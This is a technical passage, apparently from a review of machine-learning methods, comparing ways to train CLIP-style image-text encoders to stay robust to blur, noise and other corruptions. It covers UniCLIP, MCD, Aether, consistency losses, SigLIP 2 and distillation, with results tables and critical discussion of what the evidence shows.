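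A false caption doesn't affect a loss that compares the clean and degraded images directly, but this loss still trains the encoder to represent the boat even though the degraded image hides it. The methods below keep the caption in the loss and try to correct for the mismatch.

### Telling the projection head what happened

*UniCLIP* handles the mismatch by giving part of the model a description of the augmentation. For each view of an image, training works like this:

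1. The program draws a random augmentation and records its settings as 11 numbers. Four give the position and size of the crop, four the changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and one the σ of the blur. The last two record whether it flipped the image and whether it removed the colour.
2. The image encoder receives only the augmented image and turns it into a vector.
3. A small network turns the 11 settings into a second vector.
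4. The projection head, the last part of the image side, combines both vectors into the final embedding.
5. The loss compares this embedding with those of the captions and of the other images and views in the batch.

In symbols, with A for the augmentation and a(A) for the vector that describes it, the embedding is

$$z=g\big(f(A(x)),\,a(A)\big)$$

where f is the encoder and g the projection head.

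In one of the paper's examples, a colour change turns a photograph of yellow flowers orange. Without a description of the colour change, the altered image scores 3.90 with "Flowers of orange color" and 2.82 with "Flowers of yellow color". With the description, the scores are 2.72 for orange and 4.08 for yellow, because the projection head has learned to infer the likely original colour from the altered one.

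The image encoder is not given a description of the corruption, since it might learn to rely on one. If an encoder were trained with a flag for flipped images, every flipped image in training would come with the flag on. In later use, it would receive flipped images with the flag off, a combination it was never trained on.

The UniCLIP ablations support this design. The model was a ViT-B/16 pretrained from scratch for 50 epochs on CC3M, which has about 2.9 million image-caption pairs. With the same projection head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 24.46% without the description and 27.84% when the head received it. Giving the description to the encoder instead lowered accuracy to 23.25%, which is worse than giving no description.

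The benefit depended on how strongly the program altered the images:

| Views of each image | No description | Description in projection head |
|---|---|---|
| Three mild | 24.49% | 23.40% |
| One mild, two strong | 24.76% | 27.84% |
| Three strong | 22.60% | 26.43% |

The columns also differ slightly in their projection heads, which were shallower in the runs without a description. Even so, the description clearly helped when some views were strong, but not when all three were mild.

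The fall from 24.49% to 22.60% measures the harm from the flips, greyscale and much tighter crops that the strong views added without telling the model. It gives almost no evidence about blur, because the mild views had the same chance of blur, and the same colour changes, as the strong ones. Keeping one mild view seems to matter too. Fini and colleagues' recipe also kept one, and it worked without any description of the changes.

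Photographs that are already damaged pose a bigger problem, because a picture from a shaky phone doesn't come with the σ of its blur. A user would have to enter "no blur", and the projection head would then not apply the corrections it had learned to make only when given the blur level. GLIDE avoided this problem because its diffusion process sets the noise level. Training on blurred images might still have made UniCLIP's encoder more robust, but the paper's tests don't include ImageNet-C.

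### Using the mismatch as a training signal

In *Misalign, Contrast then Distill*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2023) dropped the description and tried to learn from the mismatch. Their method, MCD, also pretrains from scratch. It measures how far an augmentation has moved an image from its caption and trains the model to reproduce that distance instead of always pulling the two together.

The distances come from a teacher, a second image encoder whose weights are a running average of those of the encoder in training, the student. At first, each update keeps 99.4% of the teacher's old weights and takes 0.6% from the student. Write u for the student's embedding of the original image, u′ for that of the augmented one, and v for the caption's. Bars mark the teacher's versions. The main term of the loss is

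$$\ell_{\text{pos}}=\left|\log\frac{D(u',v)}{D(u,v)}-\log\frac{D(\bar u',v)}{D(\bar u,v)}\right|,\qquad D(u,v)=2(1-u\cdot v)$$

Each fraction measures how much further the augmented image is from the caption than the original is. The loss is zero when the student's fraction equals the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher gives the clean image a similarity of 0.30 with its caption and the blurred image 0.23. The distances are 1.40 and 1.54, a ratio of 1.10. If the student's similarities are 0.30 and 0.29, its ratio is 1.014 and the loss is about 0.08. The student can reduce the loss by moving the blurred image farther from the caption.

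Two more terms use the same log-ratio for other kinds of mismatch. One covers augmented images that fit another pair's caption, such as the blurred dog and "a blurry photo of a dog". The other covers web pairs whose captions were poor from the start. Kim and colleagues noticed that the contrastive loss works against all of these terms, because it pulls every augmented image towards its caption however bad the fit. They therefore start with the contrastive loss and reduce its weight on augmented images as training continues.

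They tested the parts with a ViT-B/32 on YFCC15M:

| Training | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrastive loss without correction | 39.6% |
| Description of the augmentation, as in UniCLIP | 42.8% |
| Main MCD term | 43.9% |
| Main term and term for other captions | 44.3% |
| All three MCD terms | 44.7% |

The rise from 39.6% to 44.7% is good evidence that the extra terms help on clean images. The comparison with UniCLIP is weaker evidence because UniCLIP's 42.8% may not come from a matching run. It equals the figure that the UniCLIP paper reports after 50 epochs, while Kim and colleagues trained for 32 epochs by default. On CC3M, the two methods were nearly level, with 28.2% for MCD and 27.8% for UniCLIP.

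MCD is practical for corruption augmentation because it needs no record of the corruption's type or severity and adds nothing to the model at inference. It can also treat two captions of the same image differently. If blur removes a sign but leaves the shop visible, a caption about the sign can move further from the blurred image than a caption about the shop.

The weakness of relying on the teacher's distances is that a large distance can have two causes. Noise may have hidden the dog, or the dog may still be visible to a person but the encoder may handle noise badly. The teacher is an average of earlier students, so it shares their weaknesses, and its distances mix the two causes. Late in training, when the contrastive loss on augmented images has faded, the student could copy the failure that corruption augmentation is meant to fix. Kim and colleagues tested classification, retrieval and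 the matching of subtly altered captions only on ordinary images, so whether this happens is an open question.

### Naming the corruption in the caption

A simpler fix is to change the caption along with the image, so that "a dog on a beach" becomes "a blurry photo of a dog on a beach". The caption is then accurate again and explains why detail is missing, though it doesn't restore an object that the corruption has hidden, such as a boat.

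Changing the caption to describe the corruption also changes what the encoder learns, because the embedding now has to record blur that the old caption trained it to ignore. If each caption in the earlier mixed batch of 32,768 pairs named the type and severity of the corruption, matching that phrase alone would narrow the candidate captions for a degraded image to about 218. Training would therefore strongly favor encoding the corruption, and by Bao and colleagues' account that leaves less of a fixed-length embedding for the class.

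*Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao, Burg et al., 2024) describes the same choice. A classifier can become insensitive to how an image looks, or keep that information and combine it with the content. Keeping it also helps with tasks such as removing blurred pictures from a dataset or telling fog from a dirty camera lens.

To find out whether existing models have this information, they altered pictures of animals in 27 ways, from noise and rotation to cartoon versions, and tested whether 39 models could identify the alteration. They scored each model by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The best CLIP-style model reached 0.47 on generated pictures and 0.50 on real ones. The models averaged 0.89 at naming the animal.

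The models were reasonably good at cartoons and sketches but poor at noise and contrast. Larger models did only slightly better. Udandarao and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that a model would need more than a trillion parameters to reach 0.7. Models tended to do better on alterations that web captions mention more often, with a correlation of 0.56 on the generated pictures. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the missing words in the captions are part of the problem.

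They then fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/32 on images whose captions named the alteration, for example "This is a cartoon image of a dog." The training covered eight of the alterations and left out the other 19. On the generated pictures, the scores were:

| Fine-tuning | Eight named alterations | 19 others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.451 | 0.457 |
| Ordinary captions, both encoders | 0.451 | 0.468 |
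| Named alterations, both encoders | 0.669 | 0.392 |
| Named alterations, text encoder only | 0.777 | 0.469 |
| Named alterations, image encoder only | 0.780 | 0.370 |

Training only the text encoder worked well, which suggests that the image embeddings already contained much of the information and the text encoder had not learned the words for it. Ramos and colleagues recovered JPEG settings from embeddings, which supports this interpretation. Whenever training included the image encoder, the model got worse at naming alterations it hadn't been trained on. This makes it less likely that captions about noise and blur would also prepare an encoder for snow.

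These scores measure whether a model can name the damage in an image. A model that improves at this could become better or worse at recognising a dog despite the damage. Maharana and colleagues found that prompts suited to degraded images barely helped ordinary CLIP models. They might help more after pretraining on captions that name the damage, because the text encoder would have learned to use such prompts.

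### Adding noise after patch embedding

In *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue against changing the pixels at all. They say that strong pixel augmentations disturb the fine match between image and text, and that pixel noise becomes uneven as soon as it enters the encoder. Their method, Aether, adds noise one step later, to the embeddings.

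A vision transformer first cuts an image into patches and multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix. The results are called patch embeddings. They are the transformer's input, unlike the single embedding that it finally produces for the whole image. Write P for this operation over the whole image x. If the noise ε is independent and equally strong in every pixel, then

$$P(x+\varepsilon)=Px+P\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}[P\varepsilon]=\sigma^2PP^{\top}$$

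The noise stays equally strong in all directions only if PPᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, a condition that a learned P generally won't meet. For example, suppose a patch has two pixels and P has rows (1, 1) and (0.2, −0.2). The first output is the sum of the pixels, and the second is 0.2 times their difference. Then PPᵀ has 2 and 0.08 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the noise variance is 25 times as large in the first output as in the second.

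Aether avoids this by mixing even Gaussian noise η directly into the patch embeddings Z, after the model has added information about each patch's position:

$$\tilde Z=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

This is the formula for GLIDE's noised images with patch embeddings in place of pixels, and a smaller ᾱ again means more noise.

In a pilot study, Choi and colleagues compared the two places to add noise. They measured the noise's unevenness as the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance. This ratio is 1 for perfectly even noise. CUB tests how well a model can tell bird species apart.

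| Noise added to | Eigenvalue ratio | CUB accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8.4 | 79.33% | 80.17% |
| Patch embeddings | 1.15 | 80.89% | 82.25% |

Aether's two-point advantage over pixel noise on ImageNet is real only if the pixel-noise run also used a standard augmentation recipe. In the paper's main results, a ViT-B trained with both Aether and that recipe scored 82.25%. Without the recipe, Aether scored 80.14%, practically the same as the pilot's figure for pixel noise.

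The covariance formula is correct, but it doesn't imply that uneven noise is worse. Because P is linear, adding noise to the pixels gives the transformer exactly the same input as adding noise with covariance σ²PPᵀ to the patch embeddings, apart from any clipping of pixel values. The reverse can also hold in a ViT-B/16, where a patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values and its embedding has 768 numbers. If P is invertible, any noise in the patch embeddings corresponds to some pattern of noise in the pixels. It's hard to see why only one of the two would ruin the image's match with its caption.

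Uneven noise may be better for training a model that has to handle grainy photographs, because camera grain passes through the same matrix and reaches the transformer just as unevenly. Independent noise is a poor imitation of blur, JPEG compression and fog wherever it is added, because these depend on the content of the picture or vary smoothly across it.

The results on CLIP also weaken the case against pixel augmentation. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on ImageNet, where it reached 83.05%. The standard recipe raised this by 1.05 points to 84.10%, and adding Aether raised it another 0.27 points to 84.37%. Three of the recipe's four parts alter or blend the pixels: RandAugment applies random changes to the image, Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. The fourth, DropPath, randomly skips parts of the network. So a recipe made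 up mostly of pixel augmentations helped CLIP more than Aether did. However, the recipe contains no Gaussian noise, and ImageNet has class labels instead of captions, so this result doesn't settle how pixel noise affects image-text matching.

The retrieval test is more relevant to that question. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16, with noise only on the image side, and tested it on 5,000 images from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The model ranked a correct caption first for 53.4% of images, up from 52.1%, and the correct image first for 33.6% of captions, up from 32.9%. Aether is evidently compatible with matching images to text. But the comparison didn't include a run with pixel noise, so it doesn't support the claim that pixel noise would have done damage.

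All of these CLIP results come from fine-tuning. In pretraining from scratch, the model could make Aether's noise negligible by producing larger patch embeddings, because the noise has a fixed size while the matrix P is still being trained. Pixel noise doesn't have this problem, because a larger P enlarges the noise along with the image.

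## Training clean and degraded versions to agree

Corruption augmentation creates a blurred or compressed copy of a training image and keeps the original. The encoder processes both versions, and a consistency loss penalises differences between its outputs. This loss doesn't require a caption, so the image-text loss can use clean images alone. This avoids training the model to match a caption that mentions a boat with an image in which added fog hides the boat.

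With a weight λ for the consistency term, the total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{image-text}}+\lambda L_{\text{cons}}$$

When λ, the weight on the consistency term, is 0, training is ordinary contrastive pretraining. Increasing λ gives more weight to agreement between the clean and degraded versions relative to matching images to captions. Degraded images may appear in both the contrastive and consistency terms or only in the consistency term.

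### Three measures of agreement

Let u be the embedding of a clean image and u′ that of its degraded version. The simplest measure of disagreement is the squared distance between them. Both vectors have length 1, so it depends only on their cosine similarity:

$$\|u'-u\|^2=\|u'\|^2+\|u\|^2-2\,u'\cdot u=2-2\,u'\cdot u$$

If the cosine is 0.8, the squared distance is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. Identical embeddings have a squared distance of 0, and perpendicular ones have 2. Some methods instead minimise the cosine distance, 1 − u′·u, which is half the squared distance, so it gives the same training if λ is twice as large.

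A contrastive consistency loss puts the clean images in the place of the captions:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{u'_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u'_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

The contrastive loss is low when a degraded image is much closer to its own clean version than to the other clean images in the batch, even if the two embeddings don't coincide. Suppose a degraded image has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own clean version and 0.5 with every other clean image in a batch of 32,768. At a temperature of τ = 0.01, the loss is practically zero, although the squared distance between the matching embeddings is still 0.4.

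The last form compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the captions. Let p_ij be the share of the weight that the model gives caption j for clean image i, and p′_ij the share for the degraded version. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, averaged over the batch, is

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p'_{ij}}$$

In the earlier three-caption example, the right caption had a weight of 0.99995 for the clean image and 0.844 for the degraded one. The divergence is about 0.17, almost exactly the degraded image's caption loss, because matching a nearly certain prediction is almost the same as matching the caption. The two losses differ when the clean image fits several captions. Suppose its weights are 60% for "a dog on a beach" and 40% for "a dog by the sea". A degraded version with the same split has a divergence of zero, but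 its caption loss is still 0.51 because the contrastive loss with captions penalizes the 40% on the second caption.

The squared distance between two images can also be large when the divergence is close to zero. Suppose noise turns u into u′ = 0.8u + 0.6d, where d is a vector of length 1 that encodes the noise and is perpendicular to u and to all three captions. The cosine is 0.8 and the squared distance 0.4, as before. The similarities with the captions fall from 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to 0.24, 0.16 and 0.144. Their order stays the same, and at τ = 0.01 the right caption keeps 99.96% of the weight, so the divergence is only about 0.0002.

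So the squared distance trains the encoder to remove all of the noise, while the divergence mostly ignores noise that doesn't change how well the image matches the captions. Leaving that noise in the embedding may still hurt a model that only compares images with text, because d takes up 36% of the embedding's squared length, and Bao and colleagues blame this kind of crowding for lost accuracy. The example is also extreme, since a real batch has more captions than an embedding has dimensions, and hardly any shift is perpendicular to all of them.

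Bolya and colleagues used the divergence to train small Perception Encoder models to copy a large one, and found that the teacher's temperature affected the results. They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/14 for 50,000 steps. With equal temperatures for teacher and student, its average accuracy over six robustness test sets rose from 66.2% to 68.0%. Halving the teacher's temperature, which concentrates its weight on fewer captions, gave 68.3%. Doubling it gave 65.2%, which is worse than no distillation. Bolya and colleagues didn't test agreement between clean and corrupted images in these runs, but using the divergence for that also requires choosing a teacher temperature.

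### Which embedding moves

The squared distance pulls on both embeddings equally. If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u'}\|u'-u\|^2=2(u'-u),\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial u}\|u'-u\|^2=-2(u'-u)$$

The clean and degraded embeddings therefore move towards each other. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, they start about 37 degrees apart. If they meet halfway, the clean embedding turns by about 18 degrees, and its cosine similarity with its original position falls to 0.95. This may make the clean embedding less accurate.

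The usual remedy is to treat the clean output as a constant, which is called stopping the gradient. The gradient from this term then flows only through the degraded branch.

Stopping the gradient through the clean embedding only removes the direct pull toward the degraded one. Both versions pass through the same encoder, so a weight update that helps with a noisy photo of a dog also slightly shifts the embedding of the clean photo, and the next step uses that shifted embedding as its target. A target computed by a separate frozen copy of the encoder stays fixed.

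Even with a frozen target, the model has to train on clean images too, either with their captions or by matching the frozen copy's embeddings of them. If it trains only on degraded images, nothing in the loss controls its output for clean ones, so it may get worse at them.

The divergence's gradient also reaches the text encoder, because the probabilities depend on the captions' embeddings. The text encoder can therefore adapt to noisy images unless the program also stops the gradient at those embeddings.

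### The trivial solution

An encoder that gives every image the same vector reduces both the squared distance and the divergence between clean and degraded versions to zero, but it is useless because it cannot distinguish a dog from a truck. Stopping the gradient through the clean embeddings prevents them from moving directly towards the degraded ones, but it does not remove this solution.

The image-text loss prevents the embeddings from collapsing completely. If all images had the same embedding, choosing the right image for a caption would be a guess among the N images in the batch, with a loss of log N, or about 10.4 for a batch of 32,768. The loss for choosing the right caption for an image would also average at least log N. The contrastive consistency loss prevents complete collapse in the same way, because it uses the other images in the batch as negatives.

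A frozen teacher also prevents collapse, where the student gives every image the same embedding. If the teacher's unit embeddings of two images are perpendicular, the best single unit vector for both lies halfway between them, and its squared distance from each is still 0.59.

Partial collapse is harder to rule out. With a large λ, the encoder can reduce the squared distance between clean and degraded versions by moving all its embeddings closer together, which also shrinks the gaps between classes. The image-text loss counteracts this to a degree that depends on λ.

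Collapse can also happen in a part of the model that the image-text loss doesn't reach. Naeem, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *SILC*, combined contrastive pretraining with a consistency loss between differently cropped views of an image. Their consistency loss doesn't compare the embeddings directly. A small extra network, or head, turns each embedding into 65,536 scores. With t for the teacher's scores and s for the student's, the loss is

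$$L_{\text{cons}}=-\sum_k P^T_k\log P^S_k,\qquad P^T=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{t-c}{0.04}\right),\quad P^S=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s}{0.1}\right)$$

The image-text loss doesn't pass through the head, so the head could produce the same scores for every image without raising that loss. Two corrections to the teacher's output guard against this. Subtracting c, a running average of the teacher's scores, keeps any one score from dominating for all images. The teacher's lower temperature concentrates its probabilities, which keeps them from becoming equally flat for all images. Used alone, each correction would encourage the failure that the other prevents.

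*GoldiCLIP* (2026), another pretraining method with this kind of loss, also subtracts running averages. It applies the loss to image representations that also depend on the captions, and cites instability or collapse as a risk of aligning them directly.

### Frozen teachers and moving averages

A frozen teacher must be trained beforehand, and its target for each image stays the same throughout the student's training, so any mistakes in the targets remain. If the teacher fails to distinguish wolves from huskies in clean photographs, the student learns the same error for snowy ones. A frozen copy of the model taken at the start of pretraining from scratch would have random weights, so its targets would not be useful.

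The alternative is a moving-average teacher like MCD's, which improves alongside the student. With θ_T for the teacher's weights and θ_S for the student's, each update is

$$\theta_T\leftarrow m\,\theta_T+(1-m)\,\theta_S$$

Naeem and colleagues set m to 0.966, so after 20 steps the teacher's old weights make up only about half of the average. With MCD's starting value of 0.994, reaching half takes about 115 steps. A slower teacher gives steadier targets but lags further behind the student.

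Many methods raise m towards 1 during training. Naeem and colleagues advise against it here, because the teacher would then almost stop learning from the image-text loss. They also found that the consistency and image-text objectives diverged unless the teacher's views were also matched with text.

For corruption augmentation, the teacher would receive the clean image and the student the degraded one. Unlike MCD's teacher, this teacher could then handle noise poorly without making its targets worse.

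In SILC, the teacher receives crops covering 40 to 100% of the image, and the student must match the teacher's output from crops covering 5 to 40%. Naeem and colleagues aimed to improve local detail for tasks such as segmentation. They pretrained each model on 20 billion image-caption examples from WebLI, with two versions of the image-text loss. One version, from SigLIP, classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not.

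| Image-text loss | Consistency loss | ImageNet zero-shot | CIFAR-100 zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 74.1% | 68.4% |
| CLIP | Yes | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| SigLIP | No | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| SigLIP | Yes | 75.8% | 69.2% |

The gain on ImageNet is modest but appears with both losses, so consistency training doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy in pretraining. The models trained with consistency also processed extra views of every image, so the comparison holds the number of examples fixed but not the amount of computing. The student's views were missing part of the scene, and these accuracies don't show whether the same loss would teach it to cope with noise.

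### Keeping altered images out of the caption loss

The Perception Encoder recipe contains a small consistency loss that would be easy to adapt to corruption. Bolya and colleagues based it on an earlier method, MaskFeat. At each training step:

1. The program duplicates one sixteenth of the images in the batch.
2. It masks part of each duplicate. In the final pretraining runs, this meant 8,192 of 131,072 images and a mask ratio of 0.4.
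3. The encoder processes the masked duplicates and the complete originals.
4. The loss compares the encoder's outputs at the masked positions with those at the same positions in the originals, and training maximises their cosine similarity.

With h_k for the output at masked position k of the original and h′_k for that of the duplicate, and M for the set of masked positions, the term can be written as

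$$L_{\text{mask}}=1-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k\in M}\frac{h'_k\cdot h_k}{\|h'_k\|\,\|h_k\|}$$

The comparison happens patch by patch, before the encoder combines its outputs into one embedding for the image.

Bolya and colleagues kept the gradients of this loss separate from those of the contrastive loss because they were concerned that training masked images against captions might make the model handle complete images worse. The model is therefore never trained to match a masked copy to a caption, although both losses still update the same encoder.

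Average accuracy over the six test sets rose only from 80.8% to 80.9%. ImageNet improved by 0.2 points and ImageNet Rendition by 0.3, while ImageNet Adversarial fell by 0.3. The experiments didn't include a comparison run that sent masked images through the contrastive loss, so the reason given for the separation is plausible but untested. None of the six test sets contains masked or digitally corrupted images, so a gain in robustness to such damage could easily have gone unnoticed.

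The procedure would work the same way with noise or blur instead of masks, except that the loss would compare all positions rather than only the masked ones. A sixteenth of the batch may well be enough, since the supervised networks described earlier needed little blurred data.

Google DeepMind's *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) also keeps augmented views out of the image-text loss, so that augmentation doesn't harm the match between images and text. It computes the image-text and captioning losses on the original image and applies two consistency losses to the augmented views.

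One of the two losses comes from SILC and gives the teacher one large view and the student eight small ones. The other replaces half of the student's patches with mask tokens and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's features at those positions. This second loss resembles Bolya and colleagues' loss but takes its target from a moving-average teacher.

Tschannen and colleagues cite SILC for the advice not to pair augmented views with captions, but SILC is less clear on this. In its method section, the image-text loss uses every large crop that the consistency loss uses, while in its list of settings, the image-text loss uses the resized original image instead. Both descriptions leave out the small crops, so the safer reading is that strongly altered views should not be paired with captions, and that pairing mildly altered ones may not matter much.

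SigLIP 2 adds its consistency losses only after 80% of training, when the teacher can start as a copy of an already capable student. This largely solves the problem of the teacher being useless early on. The weight λ depends on model size. For the smallest model, a ViT-B, it is 0.25 for the SILC loss and about 0.06 for the masked loss. Both weights are four times as large for the 400-million-parameter model.

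At 256 pixels, SigLIP 2's ViT-B/16 reached 79.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% for the original SigLIP. SigLIP 2 also added a captioning loss, changed the data mixture and fine-tuned the smaller models further, so the 2.4-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of consistency training.

### Matching noisy images to clean CLIP embeddings

Most of the experiments with heavy noise, blur or compression start from a pretrained model. Like the GLIDE team, Liu, Park and colleagues (2021) needed a noise-tolerant CLIP to guide a diffusion model. In *More Control for Free! Image Synthesis with Semantic Diffusion Guidance*, they adapted a pretrained CLIP model without captions instead of training one from scratch with captions.

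The method used two copies of CLIP's image encoder, a large ResNet. The frozen copy received the clean image x₀, and the trainable copy received a noised version x_t together with the noise level t. Training used CLIP's contrastive loss in batches of 256, with the clean images in place of the captions. This pulled each noised image's embedding towards that of its clean version and away from those of other images.

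The targets are original CLIP embeddings, so the unchanged text encoder still works with the adapted image encoder. This makes the method attractive for zero-shot classification too.

The contrastive form does little to preserve what the images in a batch have in common, though. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on one kind of picture at a time, such as faces, cats or bedrooms. If every clean embedding in a batch of faces is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, the shared part cancels when the model matches a noised image to its clean version, just as a corruption common to a whole batch did in the earlier calculation. The loss trains the encoder to tell faces apart, but the encoder may lose the shared part, which is what a caption such as "a photo of a face" describes. This hardly matters for a diffusion model that only produces faces, but a general classifier would need batches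 that mix kinds of picture or an added squared-distance term, which does include the shared part.

When generating faces from text, their method produced better-looking pictures than StyleGAN+CLIP, an older combination of an image generator with CLIP. It scored 28.4 on FID, against 57.5 for StyleGAN+CLIP. FID measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. But the method's pictures matched their descriptions less often. The right match ranked first 55% of the time, against 75% for StyleGAN+CLIP. The two systems use different image generators, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the noisy fine-tuning. Neither comparison tests classification, either.

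### Captions and clean embeddings together

In *Photo-Realistic Image Restoration in the Wild with Controlled Vision-Language Models*, Luo, Gustafsson and colleagues (2024) trained with captions to get CLIP embeddings of damaged photographs that would help a diffusion model restore them. They started from DA-CLIP, a pretrained CLIP model whose image encoder stays fixed while a trainable controller adjusts its output for degraded images. DA-CLIP learns from captions that another model writes for the clean images and from short texts that name the degradation.

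The robust version adds a loss that pulls the embedding of the degraded image towards the frozen encoder's embedding of the clean one:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\sum_k\left|u'_k-\bar u_k\right|$$

Here ū is the frozen clean embedding and k runs over its dimensions. This L1 loss adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the difference gets smaller, which may suit the mild damage Luo and colleagues were interested in. They added the term because light noise and blur are hard to describe in words. A caption can distinguish a rainy photograph from a dry one, but not two photographs with slightly different amounts of blur.

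The degradations resemble what happens to real web images better than a single corruption does. The program combines several kinds of blur with resizing, noise, JPEG compression and the ringing artefacts that sharpening can cause, and applies them in repeated stages and shuffled order. The accompanying text might read "an image with blur, noise, ringing artifacts".

Of the methods with real degradations discussed here, robust DA-CLIP comes closest to the total loss given at the start, which has captions in one term and clean embeddings in the other. Unlike Perception Encoder, it also matches degraded images to captions. It poses less risk to performance on clean images than ordinary fine-tuning does, because removing the controller restores the original CLIP encoder.

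The evidence for the L1 term is weak. Luo and colleagues improved restoration on a set of real photographs from 28.9 to 30.7 decibels of PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better, by replacing an older degradation pipeline with their own, but this changed the training images, not the loss. On three other restoration tasks, the robust model scored the same as the original DA-CLIP for raindrops (30.8) and low light (22.1), and slightly worse for noise (23.9 against 24.4). None of these comparisons removes the L1 term alone, and none measures zero-shot accuracy.

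### Consistency or just more damaged images?

Any method that adds degraded views also gives the model more damaged images to learn from, so isolating the effect of consistency requires a comparison with training on the same damaged images without it. *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (Yu, Nikandrou et al., 2023) makes this comparison for a captioning model. The model isn't CLIP-style, but its total loss has the same structure, a caption loss plus λ times a consistency loss.

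The dataset contains 39,000 photographs by people with visual impairments, many of them blurred or badly framed. Yu and colleagues added synthetic blur, contrast changes, crops, rotations and blocked-out areas, and trained the model to produce the original caption for both the unaltered and altered versions. They considered measuring the distance between the two versions' image embeddings, word scores or resulting probabilities, and used the probabilities in their main results. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. The "hard" images are those that only one or two of five people could describe.

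| Training | All test images | Hard validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 60.47 | 37.11 |
| Plus distorted copies | 62.30 | 40.00 |
| Plus distorted copies and consistency | 62.62 | 37.65 |

Most of the overall gain came from the distorted copies. Consistency training added another 0.32 CIDEr points on the full test set but lowered the score by 2.35 points on the hard images, where help matters most. The size of that drop is uncertain because there are only 1,406 hard images and CIDEr can vary between training runs.

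The result shouldn't transfer directly to CLIP, because the captioning model received its image features from a separate pretrained network and the consistency loss worked on the layers after it. In CLIP-style pretraining, the loss could change how the image encoder responds to pixels. Still, a test of consistency in CLIP-style pretraining would need this comparison, and Yu and colleagues give some reason to expect that the damaged images would account for most of any benefit.

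### Distilling vision transformers on distorted images

A more favourable result comes from models that learned from images alone. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) started with a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO, a method that trains a student to match a moving-average teacher without captions or labels. They made two copies of the model, a frozen teacher that received clean images and a student that received only distorted ones.

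The student had to match the teacher in three ways:

$$L=\|h_S-h_T\|^2+\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\|h_S^k-h_T^k\|^2+50\,L_{\text{attn}}$$

The vectors h_S and h_T summarise the whole image, and h_S^k and h_T^k describe patch k of P. These vectors don't have length 1, so the squared distance between them depends on their lengths as well as the cosine of the angle between them. L_attn is a divergence between the two networks' attention weights, which set how much each patch contributes to the summary.

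Training used about 130,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes for 25 epochs. The severe distortions were random masking of 75% or 90% of the pixels, Gaussian noise with σ of 0.3 or 0.5, and Gaussian blur with σ of 5 or 9 pixels. Alexis and colleagues then fine-tuned each student on class-labeled images with the same distortion.

They compared it with two baselines. One was the same DINO model with supervised fine-tuning on distorted images but no distillation. The other was a method by Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*, which uses a contrastive loss to recover the clean embeddings of a pretrained CLIP model from distorted images, again without captions. Accuracy on the distorted test images was as follows:

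| Distortion | Supervised fine-tuning | Contrastive recovery with CLIP | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels masked | 82.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 90% of pixels masked | 78.3% | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 87.5% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 82.6% | 77.5% | 84.6% |
| Blur, σ = 5 | 87.5% | 84.7% | 89.1% |
| Blur, σ = 9 | 80.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

Distillation beat supervised fine-tuning by 1.3 to 3.9 points in all six settings, with the same pretrained network and labels. This is better evidence for consistency training than the captioning result, but it isn't conclusive. The distilled model trained on distorted images for 25 epochs before supervised fine-tuning began, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

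The table's comparison with Ravula and colleagues doesn't show whether a squared distance works better than a contrastive loss, because the networks and their pretraining differed as well as the losses. Ravula and colleagues used a CLIP ResNet-101, while the distillation used a DINO vision transformer. Alexis and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that DINO's features make better targets than CLIP's.

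Their ablation is more useful for CLIP-style models, which produce one embedding per image. Matching only the summary vector gave 84.1% with the stronger noise and 83.6% with the stronger blur. This achieved about 70% of the full method's gain over supervised fine-tuning for noise and 90% for blur, so a simple loss on the image embedding might capture most of the benefit.

The gains were sometimes much larger on new datasets. After fine-tuning on STL-10 with heavy noise, the distilled model reached 92.1% and the supervised baseline 80.0%. On CAMELYON17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, the distilled model scored 76.0% and the baseline 56.2% with 90% of the pixels masked. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, and distillation also helped most on ImageNet when labels were scarce. Both results fit the idea that clean targets can partly replace labels.

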